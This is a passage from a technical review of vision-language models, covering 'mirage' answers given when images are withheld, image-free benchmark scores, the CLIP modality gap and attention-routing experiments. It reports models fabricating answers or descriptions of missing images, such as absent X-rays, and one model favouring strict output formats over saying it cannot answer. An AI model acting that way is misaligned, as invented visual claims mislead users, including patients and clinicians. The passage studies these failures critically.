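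### Whether the prompt leaves room to object

Some prompts make it hard for a model to say that the image is missing. In a test reported in *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI removed the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts. GPT-5.2 Thinking attempted an answer 88.8% of the time when the prompt had strict output rules, such as "Only output an integer", and 54% of the time when the rules were looser. OpenAI concluded that the model put following the format instruction ahead of saying that it couldn't answer.

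This explains only part of the result. GPT-5.1 Thinking attempted an answer about 34% of the time under both sets of rules, so the newer model was worse even when the rules were loose. The multiple-choice prompts in *Mirage* were similarly strict, telling the model that it must select exactly one answer. But the Phantom-0 questions had no such rule, and the models still produced mirages most of the time.

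When a prompt lets models answer that there is no image, some do so much more often than others. *SalArt-VQA* (2026), a benchmark about visible flaws in AI-generated pictures, reran one of its multiple-choice questions without the pictures and added the option "no image was provided". GPT-5.4 chose that option every time, but Claude Opus 4.6 chose it 32.1% of the time.

The type of question can matter just as much. *OneScene-Bench* (2026) withheld the images from 1,300 questions about scenes photographed from several viewpoints. Qwen3-VL-32B, InternVL3.5-38B and LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B never refused to answer. Gemma 4 31B refused all 300 questions about consistency and 293 of 300 about spatial relations, but only 21 of 700 about counting. Its refusals show that it could detect a missing image, but it still gave a number for almost every counting question.

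None of these results covers GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4. The rate changed a lot between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, so the older figures are a poor guide to the newest models.

### What the mirage score measures

A mirage can still contain the right answer. To measure how much of a benchmark score survives without the images, Asadi and colleagues defined the mirage score:

mirage score = accuracy without the image / accuracy with the image

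The score averaged 70% to 80% across four models (GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro) and six image and video benchmarks. It was highest on the medical benchmarks.

This sounds as if the images hardly mattered, but the score doesn't subtract what a model would get by chance. Suppose a model answers 80% of yes/no questions correctly with the image and flips a coin without it. Its mirage score is 50 / 80, or 62.5%, even though the text gave it no help at all. With four options, random guessing would give 25 / 80, or 31%. A corrected version subtracts chance from both accuracies:

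corrected score = (accuracy without the image − chance) / (accuracy with the image − chance)

Asadi and colleagues give enough figures to calculate this for three models on three benchmarks. They describe MMMU-Pro as having four options per question and the other two benchmarks as having five, so chance is 25% for MMMU-Pro and 20% for the others. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Benchmark | Model | Without image | With image | Mirage score | Corrected score |
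|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9 | 76.0 | 63 | 45 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6 | 68.0 | 73 | 57 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6 | 81.0 | 55 | 35 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9 | 65.5 | 67 | 52 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2 | 65.9 | 75 | 64 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9 | 77.8 | 49 | 31 |
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8 | 61.5 | 71 | 57 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9 | 63.5 | 71 | 57 |
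| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1 | 68.8 | 47 | 25 |

The correction lowers the average of these nine scores from 63% to 47%. Chance therefore accounts for a good part of the mirage score, but the models still did much better without images than random guessing would have.

The table also conflicts with one of the paper's main claims, that on every benchmark, each model scored more without images than it gained when they were added. Gemini 3 Pro scored 32.1% on MicroVQA without images and gained 36.7 points with them. On MedXpertQA-MM, it scored 37.9% without images and gained 39.9 points with them.

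The text of a benchmark can contain a lot of information about the answers. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On a held-out test set, it beat the frontier models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The model had learned patterns in the benchmark, such as which kinds of answers tend to be correct, that would not help with a real patient.

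### Removing the questions that models can answer blind

Asadi and colleagues propose a remedy called B-Clean. They run all the models being compared without images, remove every question that any model answered correctly, and then test the models on the remaining questions with the images restored. This removed about three quarters of each benchmark. The table shows accuracy with images before and after the removal.

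| Benchmark | Questions | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 1,730 → 428 | 76.0 → 67.1 | 68.0 → 68.2 | 81.0 → 72.8 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 2,000 → 514 | 65.5 → 41.1 | 65.9 → 39.1 | 77.8 → 52.3 |
| MicroVQA | 1,042 → 240 | 61.5 → 15.4 | 63.5 → 22.1 | 68.8 → 23.2 |

Lucky guesses would also remove many questions. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of the questions. With four options, it would be 58%. B-Clean therefore discards many questions that do need the image, so removing three quarters of the questions doesn't mean that three quarters were flawed.

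The remaining questions are also an unusual sample, because all three models got them wrong without the image. Some will have wording that points towards a wrong answer, and a model that still gives weight to the wording will do badly on those even with the image. This could explain why GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the cleaned MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from random guessing. Wrong answer keys would also lower scores.

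Asadi and colleagues note that the ranking of the models changed on two of the three benchmarks after cleaning. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places on both, but they ended up only about five questions apart on MMMU-Pro and ten on MedXpertQA-MM, too close to tell which model is better.

The MMMU-Pro result is good evidence that the models use images. All three answered 67% to 73% of the remaining questions correctly with the image, and none had answered any of those questions correctly without it. This supports *AI Can Pass Visual Tests With Its Eyes Closed* (2026), an unsigned commentary on *Mirage*, which argues that high scores without images reveal weak benchmarks rather than models that can't use images. The Phantom-0 results are still failures, though, because a model should not describe a missing X-ray, whatever the quality of the benchmarks.

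The commentary also predicts that the problem will grow as models learn more, because they will be able to answer more questions from the text. The B-Clean figures do not fit that prediction. Gemini 3 Pro answered fewer questions correctly without images than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro on all three benchmarks, though possibly only because it more often declined to answer.

### Why other questions become unanswerable

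Singla, Garg and colleagues obtained a very different result in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (June 2026). They took 540 images from 21 existing benchmarks and kept the original questions as a baseline. Gemini 2.5 Pro then wrote four new questions for each image, using different amounts of the original text. Without the images, the accuracy of six open models fell to between 1% and 9%. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for two of them.

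| Question | Qwen3.5-9B with image | Qwen3.5-9B without | InternVL3.5-8B with image | InternVL3.5-8B without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original question | 69.3 | 8.7 | 50.2 | 6.7 |
| Harder rewrite of the original | 45.7 | 5.4 | 20.6 | 5.4 |
| Combined from smaller questions about the image | 56.8 | 6.1 | 28.9 | 9.1 |
| Combined from a series of smaller questions and the original | 58.7 | 8.7 | 36.1 | 9.4 |
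| Written from the image alone | 42.0 | 3.9 | 15.9 | 3.7 |

On the original questions, Qwen3.5-9B's mirage score would be only 13%. The contrast with *Mirage* comes largely from the design of the questions. The new questions don't list answer options, so a guess is rarely right. Gemini was also instructed not to describe or hint at what the image shows, whereas a medical benchmark question may include a patient's history that suggests the diagnosis. The models also differ. Singla and colleagues did not run the larger commercial models without images, partly because of cost, so those models might score above 9%.

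Ahmed and colleagues express the role of the question as a quantity:

information from the image = H(answer | question) − H(answer | question, image)

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is the uncertainty about the answer for someone who has read only the question, and the second is what remains after they see the image. If the answer is easy to guess from the question, the difference is close to zero and removing the image lowers accuracy only slightly. Ahmed and colleagues compared accuracy with and without images in ten subject areas, though they did not calculate this difference in entropy directly. The gain in accuracy from the image ranged from 1.2 to 77.3 percentage points.

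A model would score close to zero in Singla and colleagues' test whether it invented an answer to every question or declined every time, so the low accuracy doesn't show that the models detected the missing images. The result contradicts the idea that models can generally answer benchmark questions without the images, but it is compatible with the high mirage rates on Phantom-0.

Singla and colleagues also treat the drop in scores from the original questions to the new ones as a sign that models rely on text. Every model they tested did worst on the questions written from the image alone. But Qwen3.5-9B lost 27 points with the image and only about five without it, so losing answers it could guess from the text explains little of the drop. Scores fell mainly because the new questions are harder. They also ask about different things, so the comparison doesn't test wording alone. Gemini's answer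 keys were less reliable too, and human reviewers corrected 42.8% of the keys for questions written from the image alone.

Singla and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a separate version of Qwen3.5-4B for each of the four kinds of new question. Accuracy rose for all four, by 17 to 27 points on questions about 100 held-out images and from 40.9% to between 48.6% and 58.4% on 200 questions from other sources. They conclude that training can partly remove the reliance on text. But the training rewarded correct, properly formatted answers, so the model may have improved at reasoning or formatting without relying on the text any less.

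### Comparing answers with and without the image

Anyone who uses a vision-language model can run the same test by sending each question with and without its image, keeping the wording identical, and comparing the answers. The prompt should not mention that the image is missing, because doing so changed how GPT-5.1 answered. It should also allow the model to decline, because a strict output format can otherwise hide that the model detected that the image was missing.

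If accuracy barely changes without the image, the benchmark is a poor test of vision for that model. On a single question, getting the same answer with and without the image proves little, because the image may support the answer the model would have guessed anyway. Two random answers to a yes/no question also match half the time. A more informative test replaces the image with one that has a different right answer. If the model still gives the same answer, it didn't use the part of the image that matters.

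Asadi and colleagues suggest building this comparison into deployed systems. They report that a companion system for heart imaging, which compares its component models' answers with and without the image, reduced its mirage rate to zero while preserving diagnostic accuracy. This requires at least one extra run per question.

Training can also teach a model to decline to answer. Ahmed and colleagues trained ten open models to answer questions paired with the right image and refuse those paired with a blank or wrong one. On questions with blank or wrong images, the rate of unsupported answers fell from 45% to 88% before training to 3% to 18% afterwards. Blank images no longer caused mirages, and most of the remaining errors involved a wrong image of the right type, such as another patient's X-ray. The trained models also refused some questions that had the right image. In four training runs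 of one model, the rate of these false refusals ranged from 3.5% to 25%.

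## The view that image and text are represented too far apart

The geometric explanation is that the modality gap gives phrases such as "the four waterlilies" their influence. On this view, a language model that learned from text makes poor use of image tokens because they look nothing like text, so it relies on the words instead.

This view is appealing because the gap is large, easy to measure and present in many models. *Hallucination Augmented Contrastive Learning for Multimodal Large Language Model* (2023) examined how image and text tokens are distributed inside the model to look for the source of hallucination, and found a significant gap between them. The survey *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) takes this gap as a sign that current projectors "are not effective in mapping visual representations" into the language model's text space.

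*TokenSwap* (2026), a benchmark that replaces words in a prompt with matching pictures, also uses the term "modality gap", but to mean a difference in performance between text and images. Accuracy fell by 13.5 percentage points when the prompt included one such picture.

### Measuring the gap in CLIP

CLIP turns a whole image or a whole caption into one vector, called an embedding, and scales it to length one. All the embeddings therefore lie on the surface of a sphere in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, introduced the modality gap as the difference between the average image embedding and the average caption embedding:

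gap = (x₁ + … + xₙ) / n − (y₁ + … + yₙ) / n

Here xᵢ is the embedding of image i and yᵢ is the embedding of its caption. The size of the gap is the length of this difference, which can range from 0 to 2. For CLIP, the gap was 0.82 on 5,000 images and captions from MSCOCO.

Two sets of vectors can have nearly the same average without overlapping, so Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe (2024), in *It's Not a Modality Gap*, also trained a linear classifier to tell image embeddings from text embeddings. An accuracy of 50% means the classifier can't separate the two sets, and 100% means a flat boundary divides them perfectly.

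The distance between averages also doesn't account for how widely the embeddings spread. In *Two Effects, One Trigger*, Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024) proposed a measure of the gap relative to that spread. It divides the average distance between an image and its own caption by a total that also includes the typical distances among images and among captions.

That space can be very small. In *On the Cone Effect and Modality Gap in Medical Vision–Language Embeddings*, Restrepo, Martins and colleagues (2026) averaged the embeddings of each dataset and measured the length of the average, R. R is close to 0 if the embeddings point in all directions and 1 if they all point the same way. For CLIP's image embeddings, R was 0.69 on the everyday photographs of COCO-QA and 0.97 on the chest X-rays of MIMIC-CXR. The average cosine between two embeddings is R squared, or about 0.94 for the X-rays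 and 0.48 for the photographs.

### The contrastive loss

CLIP learns from batches of N images and their captions. For each image, it has to pick out the right caption from the N in the batch. This half of the loss is:

loss = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ e^(xᵢ·yᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ e^(xᵢ·yⱼ/τ) ]

The product xᵢ·yⱼ is the cosine of the angle between image i and caption j. The other half of the loss swaps the roles of images and captions, and training minimises the average of the two.

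The temperature τ sets how much small differences in cosine matter. CLIP adjusts τ during training to a final value of 0.01. At that value, a caption whose cosine is 0.1 higher than another's gets e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times the weight.

Restrepo and colleagues split the loss into an attraction between each image and its own caption and a repulsion between each image and the captions in the batch. This repulsion does not act between images, so it favours moving images away from captions.

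Adding the same amount to every cosine doesn't change the loss, because the extra factor cancels between the top and bottom of the fraction. A right caption at 0.3 and a wrong one at 0.1 produce exactly the same loss as 0.9 and 0.7. This matters for the gap because the loss rewards scoring the right caption well above the wrong ones, and doesn't directly require images and captions to be close.

### Competing accounts of the cause

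Liang and colleagues argued that the gap exists before training starts. In a deep network, the embeddings of very different inputs tend to point in similar directions, so they fill only a narrow cone. On MSCOCO, the average cosine between two embeddings was 0.47 for CLIP's image encoder and 0.51 for its text encoder. In an untrained image network, it was 0.99. The nonlinear steps between layers appear to cause this. A common one replaces negative numbers with zero, after which no two vectors can point in opposite directions. Networks without such steps showed little of the effect.

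Each set of random weights also produces its own cone. Liang and colleagues initialised one network 25 times, gave every copy the same data and got 25 distinct cones. CLIP has two encoders with different random weights, so its image and caption embeddings are in separate cones before training begins.

To see what training adds, Liang and colleagues trained two versions of CLIP from scratch on MSCOCO at a temperature of 0.01. In the ordinary version, the gap grew from 1.19 to 1.30. In the other, they first rotated the text embeddings onto the image embeddings, and the gap grew from 0.04 to 0.75. They describe the loss as preserving the gap, but the second run shows that training can also create one. The starting position still mattered, since the second version's final gap was little more than half as large as the ordinary version's.

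Schrodi and colleagues consider the cones a minor factor, partly because a gap also emerged in their own runs that started without one. They attribute the gap mainly to the difference in information between images and captions. A photograph might show a cat, a red sofa and a window, while its caption mentions only the cat. The image doesn't indicate which details the caption will include, so the image encoder can't match the caption exactly. To test this explanation, they made images of handwritten digits that varied in features such as thickness, size and colour, then changed how many of these features the captions mentioned while keeping the images the same. From this and a similar test on real captions, they concluded that the information imbalance is the main cause of the gap.

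Fahim and colleagues removed all these causes at once. They replaced CLIP's text encoder with a second image encoder, moved both encoders' embeddings into the same cone and trained on 2,048 pairs of identical images, which left only one modality, no mismatched pairs and no difference in information. The classifier was right 50% of the time at the start and 100% of the time after training had reduced the loss to zero. Fahim and colleagues therefore blame the contrastive loss itself, which in their view leaves the embeddings crowded into a small part of a high-dimensional space.

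This result shows that the two sets of embeddings can separate even when they carry the same information, but differences in information could still affect the size of the gap. In this experiment, the distance between the averages rose only from 0.00 to 0.06 (or to about 0.24, if the reported figure is a squared distance, as the paper's formula indicates). CLIP's gap is several times larger, and sparse captions could account for much of the difference.

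Yi, Douady and Chen's *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (October 2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about the loss. It proves that at the lowest possible loss, with unlimited data in a single batch, each image coincides with its caption and the gap is zero. The average image and text embeddings still converge if each modality has to stay in a cone of fixed width. But if the embeddings collapse into two different hyperplanes (flat subspaces with one dimension fewer than the whole space), the gap persists, shrinking only to the smallest possible angle between the two. Yi and colleagues conclude that this collapse is the true origin of the gap. They found that CLIP's embeddings leave some dimensions unused, but the theorem doesn't explain why images and captions should collapse into different subspaces.

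In July 2026, Mager, Nassar and Hansen's *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* again attributed the gap to the loss. They gave two image encoders identical starting weights and trained them on pairs of differently distorted copies of the same handwritten digit. At a temperature of 0.01, the encoders' average outputs moved 0.75 apart, and a classifier could always tell which encoder an output came from. At 0.09, the averages were only 0.07 apart, and the classifier did little better than chance. CLIP's temperature starts at 0.07 and ends training at 0.01, the value that produced the largest gap in this experiment.

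Their explanation depends on mistakes that the encoders can't avoid. Suppose the right caption has a cosine of 0.6 with an image and a wrong one has 0.7. With these two captions and a temperature of 0.01, the loss is log(1 + e¹⁰), or about 10. If all the differences between cosines shrink to a tenth, the ranking is still wrong but the loss falls to log(1 + e), or about 1.3. When the ranking is right by the same margin, the shrinkage raises the loss from almost zero to only about 0.3. In this invented example, shrinking the differences lowers the average loss if the encoders get more than about 3.5% of the cases wrong. Any given image then has similar cosines with all the captions, and Mager and colleagues identify this bunching with the gap. The explanation accounts for the bunching better than for the distance between images and text, because the loss would be the same if the cosines were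 bunched near 1.

The two theories conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Yi and colleagues describe encoders that can reach the ideal arrangement, or cones whose width can't change. Mager and colleagues describe encoders that make errors and can narrow their cones to reduce the loss from those errors. Both groups agree that perfect encoders would have no gap. Mager and colleagues' account may also fit with Schrodi and colleagues', since captions that omit most of an image make some errors unavoidable. It fits less well with Fahim and colleagues' result, where the loss reached zero and the two sets still separated, though only slightly. No account yet explains every result, but according to the later ones, the initial cones are not the main cause.

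### A gap that loses no information

A simple example shows how CLIP can match images with captions despite a gap. Let u be a vector of length one that represents the content, such as "three waterlilies". Give each image and its caption the same content, plus one extra coordinate that marks the modality:

- image = (√0.75 · u, 0.5)
- caption = (√0.75 · u, −0.5)

Both vectors have length one, because 0.75 + 0.25 = 1. If the contents are spread evenly in all directions, they average to zero, so the average image is (0, 0.5) and the average caption is (0, −0.5). The gap between these averages is 1, larger than CLIP's.

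An image and its own caption have a cosine of 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. If two contents are unrelated, with vectors at right angles, the cosine between one's image and the other's caption is 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. The right caption's cosine is therefore 0.75 higher. At a temperature of 0.01, its weight is e⁷⁵ times that of the wrong one, and the loss is practically zero. A linear classifier could identify the modality every time from the last coordinate alone, much as in Fahim and colleagues' experiment.

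Two unrelated images have a cosine of 0 + 0.25 = 0.25, so an image is closer to an irrelevant image than to an irrelevant caption. This could hurt a search that mixes images and captions, but it doesn't hurt matching images with captions. The content is still intact, because dropping the last coordinate and rescaling the rest recovers u.

A gap alone therefore doesn't imply lost information, but a very large gap can still do harm. If the extra coordinate is h for images and −h for captions, the gap is 2h and the right caption scores 1 − h² higher than a wrong one. That margin is 0.83 for a gap the size of CLIP's but only 0.10 for a gap of 1.9.

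Schrodi and colleagues found that, as in the example, CLIP's image and caption embeddings have similar averages in most dimensions and very different averages in a few. Two dimensions are enough to separate the modalities perfectly. In the example, two images are neighbours exactly when their captions are, but this doesn't hold in CLIP. When Schrodi and colleagues ranked the neighbours of each class of object among the image embeddings and again among the text embeddings, the two rankings disagreed about half the time on four of their five sets of classes, roughly as often as unrelated rankings would. Image and caption embeddings therefore differ in more than their position, and some of that further difference, which the size of the gap doesn't measure, could involve lost content.

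The size of the gap is also a poor predictor of performance. Schrodi and colleagues compared 98 contrastive models and found that those with larger gaps scored the same or slightly better at matching captions to images and classifying images. They attribute this to other factors, such as model size. When they controlled for these factors, models with smaller gaps scored better.

### From CLIP to the language model

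A gap in CLIP does not necessarily carry over to a vision-language model. CLIP's gap is between the outputs of its image encoder and its text encoder, but LLaVA discards the text encoder. The relevant comparison in LLaVA is between image tokens and the language model's text tokens, which played no part in CLIP's training.

CLIP's loss also applies to one embedding for the whole image, not to the patch vectors that the projector transforms. In the example above, a projector could remove the gap by multiplying the last coordinate by zero. Measurements would be needed to tell whether a trained projector does something similar.

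Shukor and Cord (2024), in *Implicit Multimodal Alignment*, showed that a gap can arise inside the language model without CLIP. They trained only the connection between frozen language models and encoders for images, video and audio that had never been trained to match text. Inside Vicuna-1.5-7B, the language model behind LLaVA-1.5, the tokens from these encoders and the text tokens still occupied separate narrow cones. CLIP's contrastive loss can't have caused this gap, so an explanation of CLIP's gap doesn't account for the gap inside the language model, which is the one that matters for hallucination.

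*Mind the Gap No More* (2026) shows theoretically that a model with a separate image encoder starts with a gap between image and text at the input to the language model, while one with a single tokenizer for both modalities has an expected gap of zero. The proof assumes that the initial vectors are drawn at random and that, in the single-tokenizer case, both modalities share the same distribution. It therefore describes an untrained model, and training could still push the two modalities apart.

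### Comparing image and text tokens layer by layer

Huang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering Cross-Modal Alignment in Large Vision-Language Models with Modality Integration Rate*, proposed a measure of the gap inside the language model. They run a set of images and texts through the model and collect the image tokens and text tokens after each layer. Vectors grow longer in deeper layers, so they rescale both kinds of token by the factor that gives the text tokens an average length of one. They also remove extreme outliers. The Modality Integration Rate (MIR) is then:

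MIR = log Σₖ [ |mₖ − tₖ|² + Tr(Mₖ + Tₖ − 2(MₖTₖ)^½) ]

For each layer k, mₖ is the average image token and tₖ is the average text token, so the first term is the squared distance between the averages, as in CLIP. Mₖ and Tₖ are the covariance matrices, which describe how the image and text tokens spread around their averages, and Tr adds up a matrix's diagonal entries. The second term is zero when the two spreads are the same. A lower MIR means image and text tokens have more similar distributions.

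In most of the models that Huang and colleagues examined, the gap was largest in the first layers and narrowed up to the middle layers. The MIR of LLaVA-1.5 7B barely changed when they replaced the images' captions with unrelated news text. MIR is therefore a stable measure of the distance between modalities, but it can't show whether the model has connected an image with the right words.

They used the MIR to predict how well a model would perform after full training. The table shows some of their results for models based on LLaVA-1.5 7B. The MIR comes from the first stage of training, and the scores were measured after the second.

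| First stage of training | MIR | Average of nine benchmarks | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest captions | 3.588 | 63.8 | 86.0 |
| Longest captions | 3.218 | 64.4 | 86.0 |
| Language model frozen | 3.001 | 64.0 | 85.5 |
| Language model trained | 2.656 | 65.9 | 86.1 |
| Two-layer projector | 3.182 | 63.9 | 86.2 |
| Q-Former | 3.673 | 53.7 | 76.7 |

Within each pair, the lower MIR goes with the higher average. POPE, the only hallucination benchmark among the nine, hardly changes in the first two pairs. Longer captions reduced the summed distance by about 31% (if the logarithm is natural) but did not change the POPE score.

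The large drop in POPE occurs in the model that uses a Q-Former, a connector that extracts information from the image through attention. This model's MIR is only slightly higher than that of the model trained on the shortest captions, but its POPE score is more than nine points lower. Most of the difference is probably due to something other than the modality gap, such as image information that the Q-Former did not pass on.

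The measured distance also depends on where in the model it is measured. A language model keeps a running vector for each token, and each layer adds something to it. In Shukor and Cord's version of LLaVA-1.5 with a frozen language model, the running vectors of the average image token and the average text token had a cosine similarity of about 0.15. Within the layers, after the attention step, the similarity was about 0.58. The tokens are therefore much closer inside the layers, where the model processes them, than between layers.

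*The Unseen Bias* (2025) reports that image tokens also have much longer vectors than text tokens in the mainstream open models it examined. According to the paper, this could matter because current language models usually rescale a token's vector before each processing step, then add the result to the original, unscaled vector. The addition is therefore no larger for a long vector than for a short one, and it turns the long vector less. Adding a vector of length 1 at right angles turns a vector of length 1 by 45 degrees, but a vector of length 10 by only about 6 degrees. Image tokens thus change direction slowly, which the paper calls "representational inertia".

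Averaging over image tokens can also mislead when the tokens are not all alike. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) found that about 40% of image tokens are nearly the same whatever the image shows. The other 60%, which carry the information about the image, cluster near the centre of the text tokens. Suppose these informative tokens sat exactly at that centre and the others lay at a distance of 1 in one direction. The average image token would then be 0.4 from the centre, even though all the informative tokens were at the centre.

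### The argument from the gap to hallucination

The geometric explanation needs each of the following premises:

1. Inside the language model, image tokens and text tokens occupy different regions. *Measured directly in several open models.*
2. Image tokens therefore resemble nothing that the language model learned from. *Measured in part, with evidence against it.*
3. The language model uses them poorly because they are unfamiliar. *Measured only indirectly.*
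4. When it uses the image poorly for this reason, it relies on the text and hallucinates. *Supported only by correlations.*

Whether image tokens seem unfamiliar to the language model depends on which text they are compared with. At the input, a word's vector represents the word in isolation, and later layers add its context. *LatentLens* (2026) compares image tokens with words that already have a context. In one randomly chosen example, the nearest isolated words at the language model's input were "hairy", "Skinny" and "flashy", while the nearest words in context came from phrases such as "the cat's tail is frizzy". The paper finds that these phrases consistently describe the images better than isolated words do. Image tokens may therefore resemble text from a later stage of processing, which the language model can already process.

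Shukor and Cord also compared which of the language model's weights mattered most for each kind of input. The most important weights for one set of image questions overlapped about as much with those for text (0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1) as with those for another set of image questions (0.69). This would be unlikely if the model treated image tokens as entirely unlike text. The view that image and text are represented too far apart also suits a frozen language model better than one trained extensively on images, such as Qwen3-VL's.

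Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) provide some of the evidence that the language model uses image tokens poorly. In *Process then Retrieve*, they found that image tokens change little from layer to layer in PaliGemma-3B, a small open model from Google. When they copied the image tokens from layers 2 to 4 into layers 15 to 17, near the end of the model, its predictions barely changed, but doing the same with text tokens changed the predictions drastically.

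This test is weaker than it looks. The text tokens include the position from which the model predicts the next word, so overwriting them was bound to disrupt the prediction. Overwriting the image tokens may have had no effect because the model had already extracted the relevant information from them, as Ogata and Nakashima's experiments with noise suggest for Gemma 4 12B. Slow change does not necessarily indicate a problem either. Shanbhag and colleagues argue that image tokens arrive already rich in meaning because the encoder has processed them, whereas text tokens must build up their meaning inside the language model.

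They also found that the average image token received much less attention than the average text token, between 0.0002 and 0.0009 in most layers compared with about 0.005. But PaliGemma has 1,024 image tokens, and the question contained only about ten text tokens. The image as a whole would therefore have received between 20% and 90% of the attention in those layers, and the question about 5%. The reported peak of 0.0013 for image tokens can't be right as an average, because 1,024 tokens at that level would receive more than 100% of the attention.

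To test unfamiliarity more directly, Shanbhag and colleagues replaced a few image tokens at the input with the most similar text tokens from the image's caption. The model then attended more to those positions. They argue that a change in meaning can't explain this, because the replacements mean the same as the originals. But the most similar word in a caption may mean something quite different from a patch of the image, and the replacement would also change the length of the vector. The result shows that the model treats image and text tokens differently, but not that it fails to use the image.

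The link to hallucination is the least tested part of the argument. Shukor and Cord tracked a version of LLaVA-1.5 through training and found that hallucination fell as image and text tokens became more similar. They saw the same pattern across several variants of the model and concluded that poor alignment is the main cause of hallucination. But training improves many things at once, including how well the projector conveys the image, so it could explain both trends. Experiments that deliberately narrow the gap provide a stronger test.

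Even if all four premises hold, they explain a general tilt towards text better than the effect of a particular phrase. LLaVA's image tokens don't depend on the prompt, so the image starts equally far from the text whether or not the prompt mentions "the four waterlilies". A supporter of the geometric explanation could reply that when the image signal is weak, the prompt determines the answer, and the false "four" makes that answer wrong. If so, among models that perceive the image equally well, false presuppositions should mislead those with a larger gap more. None of these studies tested that prediction.

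## The view that the language model copies the prompt

The copying explanation accounts more directly for the effect of a particular phrase. In this account, attention heads copy "four" from the prompt into the answer, even if the image tokens accurately represent three waterlilies. The evidence comes from experiments that block routes through a model and record how its answers change.

### How the image reaches the answer

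In most open vision-language models, the image comes before the prompt, and each token can attend only to earlier tokens. Information can therefore flow from the image tokens to the prompt tokens, but not the other way. The answer comes last, so its tokens can attend to both.

In *What's in the Image?*, Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024) tested how much each route matters. They gave InternVL2-76B, which is about ten times the size of most models in this literature, 80 photographs and the prompt "describe the image". While the model wrote its answers, the prompt received over 60% of the attention but made up less than 5% of the tokens. They then blocked one route at a time. They used a language model to compare the objects in each new description with those in the original, and scored the match with F1.

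- With attention from the answer to the image blocked, the model still described the main objects, and F1 was 0.4.
- With attention from the prompt to the image blocked, F1 was 0, even though the answer could still attend to every image token. The model apologised repeatedly or wrote that it couldn't describe images.

The judging model listed objects inconsistently, so even nearly unaltered descriptions scored only about 0.8. The prompt's tokens alone were enough to reach about half of that practical maximum, which means they held a summary of the image.

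The summary was coarse. Without direct access to the image, the model mentioned a pigeon but not the bagel under its feet, and it described a Marine's white cap as black. Kaduri and colleagues also had the model answer yes/no questions about an image using only the image information stored in the tokens of the earlier prompt. It was right 73.5% of the time about the type of scene, but only 46.7% of the time about numbers and about colours, slightly worse than guessing.

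The score of 0 doesn't prove that an answer can't draw on the image directly. Prompt tokens that hold no visual information may resemble those of a prompt sent without an image, which would explain the apologies. The model also drew details directly from the image into its answer when both routes were open. Access to the image in layers 20 to 40 alone, about a quarter of the model, restored F1 to between 0.75 and 0.81.

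These results suggest why a prompt's wording has so much influence. If the answer depends on a summary of the image held in the prompt's own tokens, then a false word in the prompt occupies the same tokens as the evidence against it. This is an inference, because the prompt used to get these results, "describe the image", contains nothing false.

### Later tests of this route

In *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024) found a similar route in four LLaVA models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. They blocked attention in different layers while the models answered questions such as whether a door was to the left or right of a bed. The lower layers passed general information about the whole image to the question's tokens. The middle layers then passed on information about the objects the question mentioned, and the higher layers moved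 the combined result to the last position in the sequence, where the model predicts the answer.

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, found that information takes a different route in LLaVA-1.5-7B. They asked the model, "What is the main object in the image?" and measured which text tokens needed access to the image. Visual information went to the marker that opens the model's reply, and the question's words received no significant amount. When only three tokens of that marker could receive visual information, the model kept 97.7% of its score for the right answer. They conclude that the question's meaning moves to the marker first, and that attention heads then retrieve the matching information from the image.

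The type of question may explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues used questions that mostly named objects, so information about a bed could go to the word "bed", whereas "What is the main object in the image?" doesn't name one. Kim and colleagues also ran their test with only the most important heads switched on, which could have removed weaker routes through the question's words.

The newest test, from July 2026, supports Kaduri and colleagues for short answers. In *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL-32B to count things in real photographs. Accuracy fell when they blocked attention to the image from the question, but they observed no effect when they blocked it from the answer or from the marker that opens the answer. When the model reasoned step by step, however, it lost accuracy if the answer could not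 attend to the image.

A further experiment showed that text tokens can hold visual information that their words don't state. Using synthetic scenes, Osaka and colleagues gave the model the same first 64 tokens of an answer in two conditions. Blocking the rest of the answer from attending to the image lowered accuracy by 6 points (from 87% to 81%) when the question's tokens had been able to attend to the image, and by 14 points (from 80% to 66%) when they had not. Because the words were the same in both conditions, the 8-point difference came from visual information the text tokens had taken in. The size of this difference is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 1 to 15 points.

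Osaka and colleagues also found that a model could use text in place of the image. When a description in the prompt stated the colours needed to answer a question, blocking the answer's attention to the image had little or no effect on accuracy. Accuracy fell more when the description covered the same scene but left out the colours.

The model's own words had a similar effect. Before the model had written down the relevant colours, swapping in the internal image data of an altered scene moved its answers towards the count in that scene. After it had written them, the swap had no observed effect. This suggests how false text could displace the image, and why a model that has already written "four" might go on to describe a fourth flower. The experiment doesn't show that false text does this, because the descriptions in the prompt were true.

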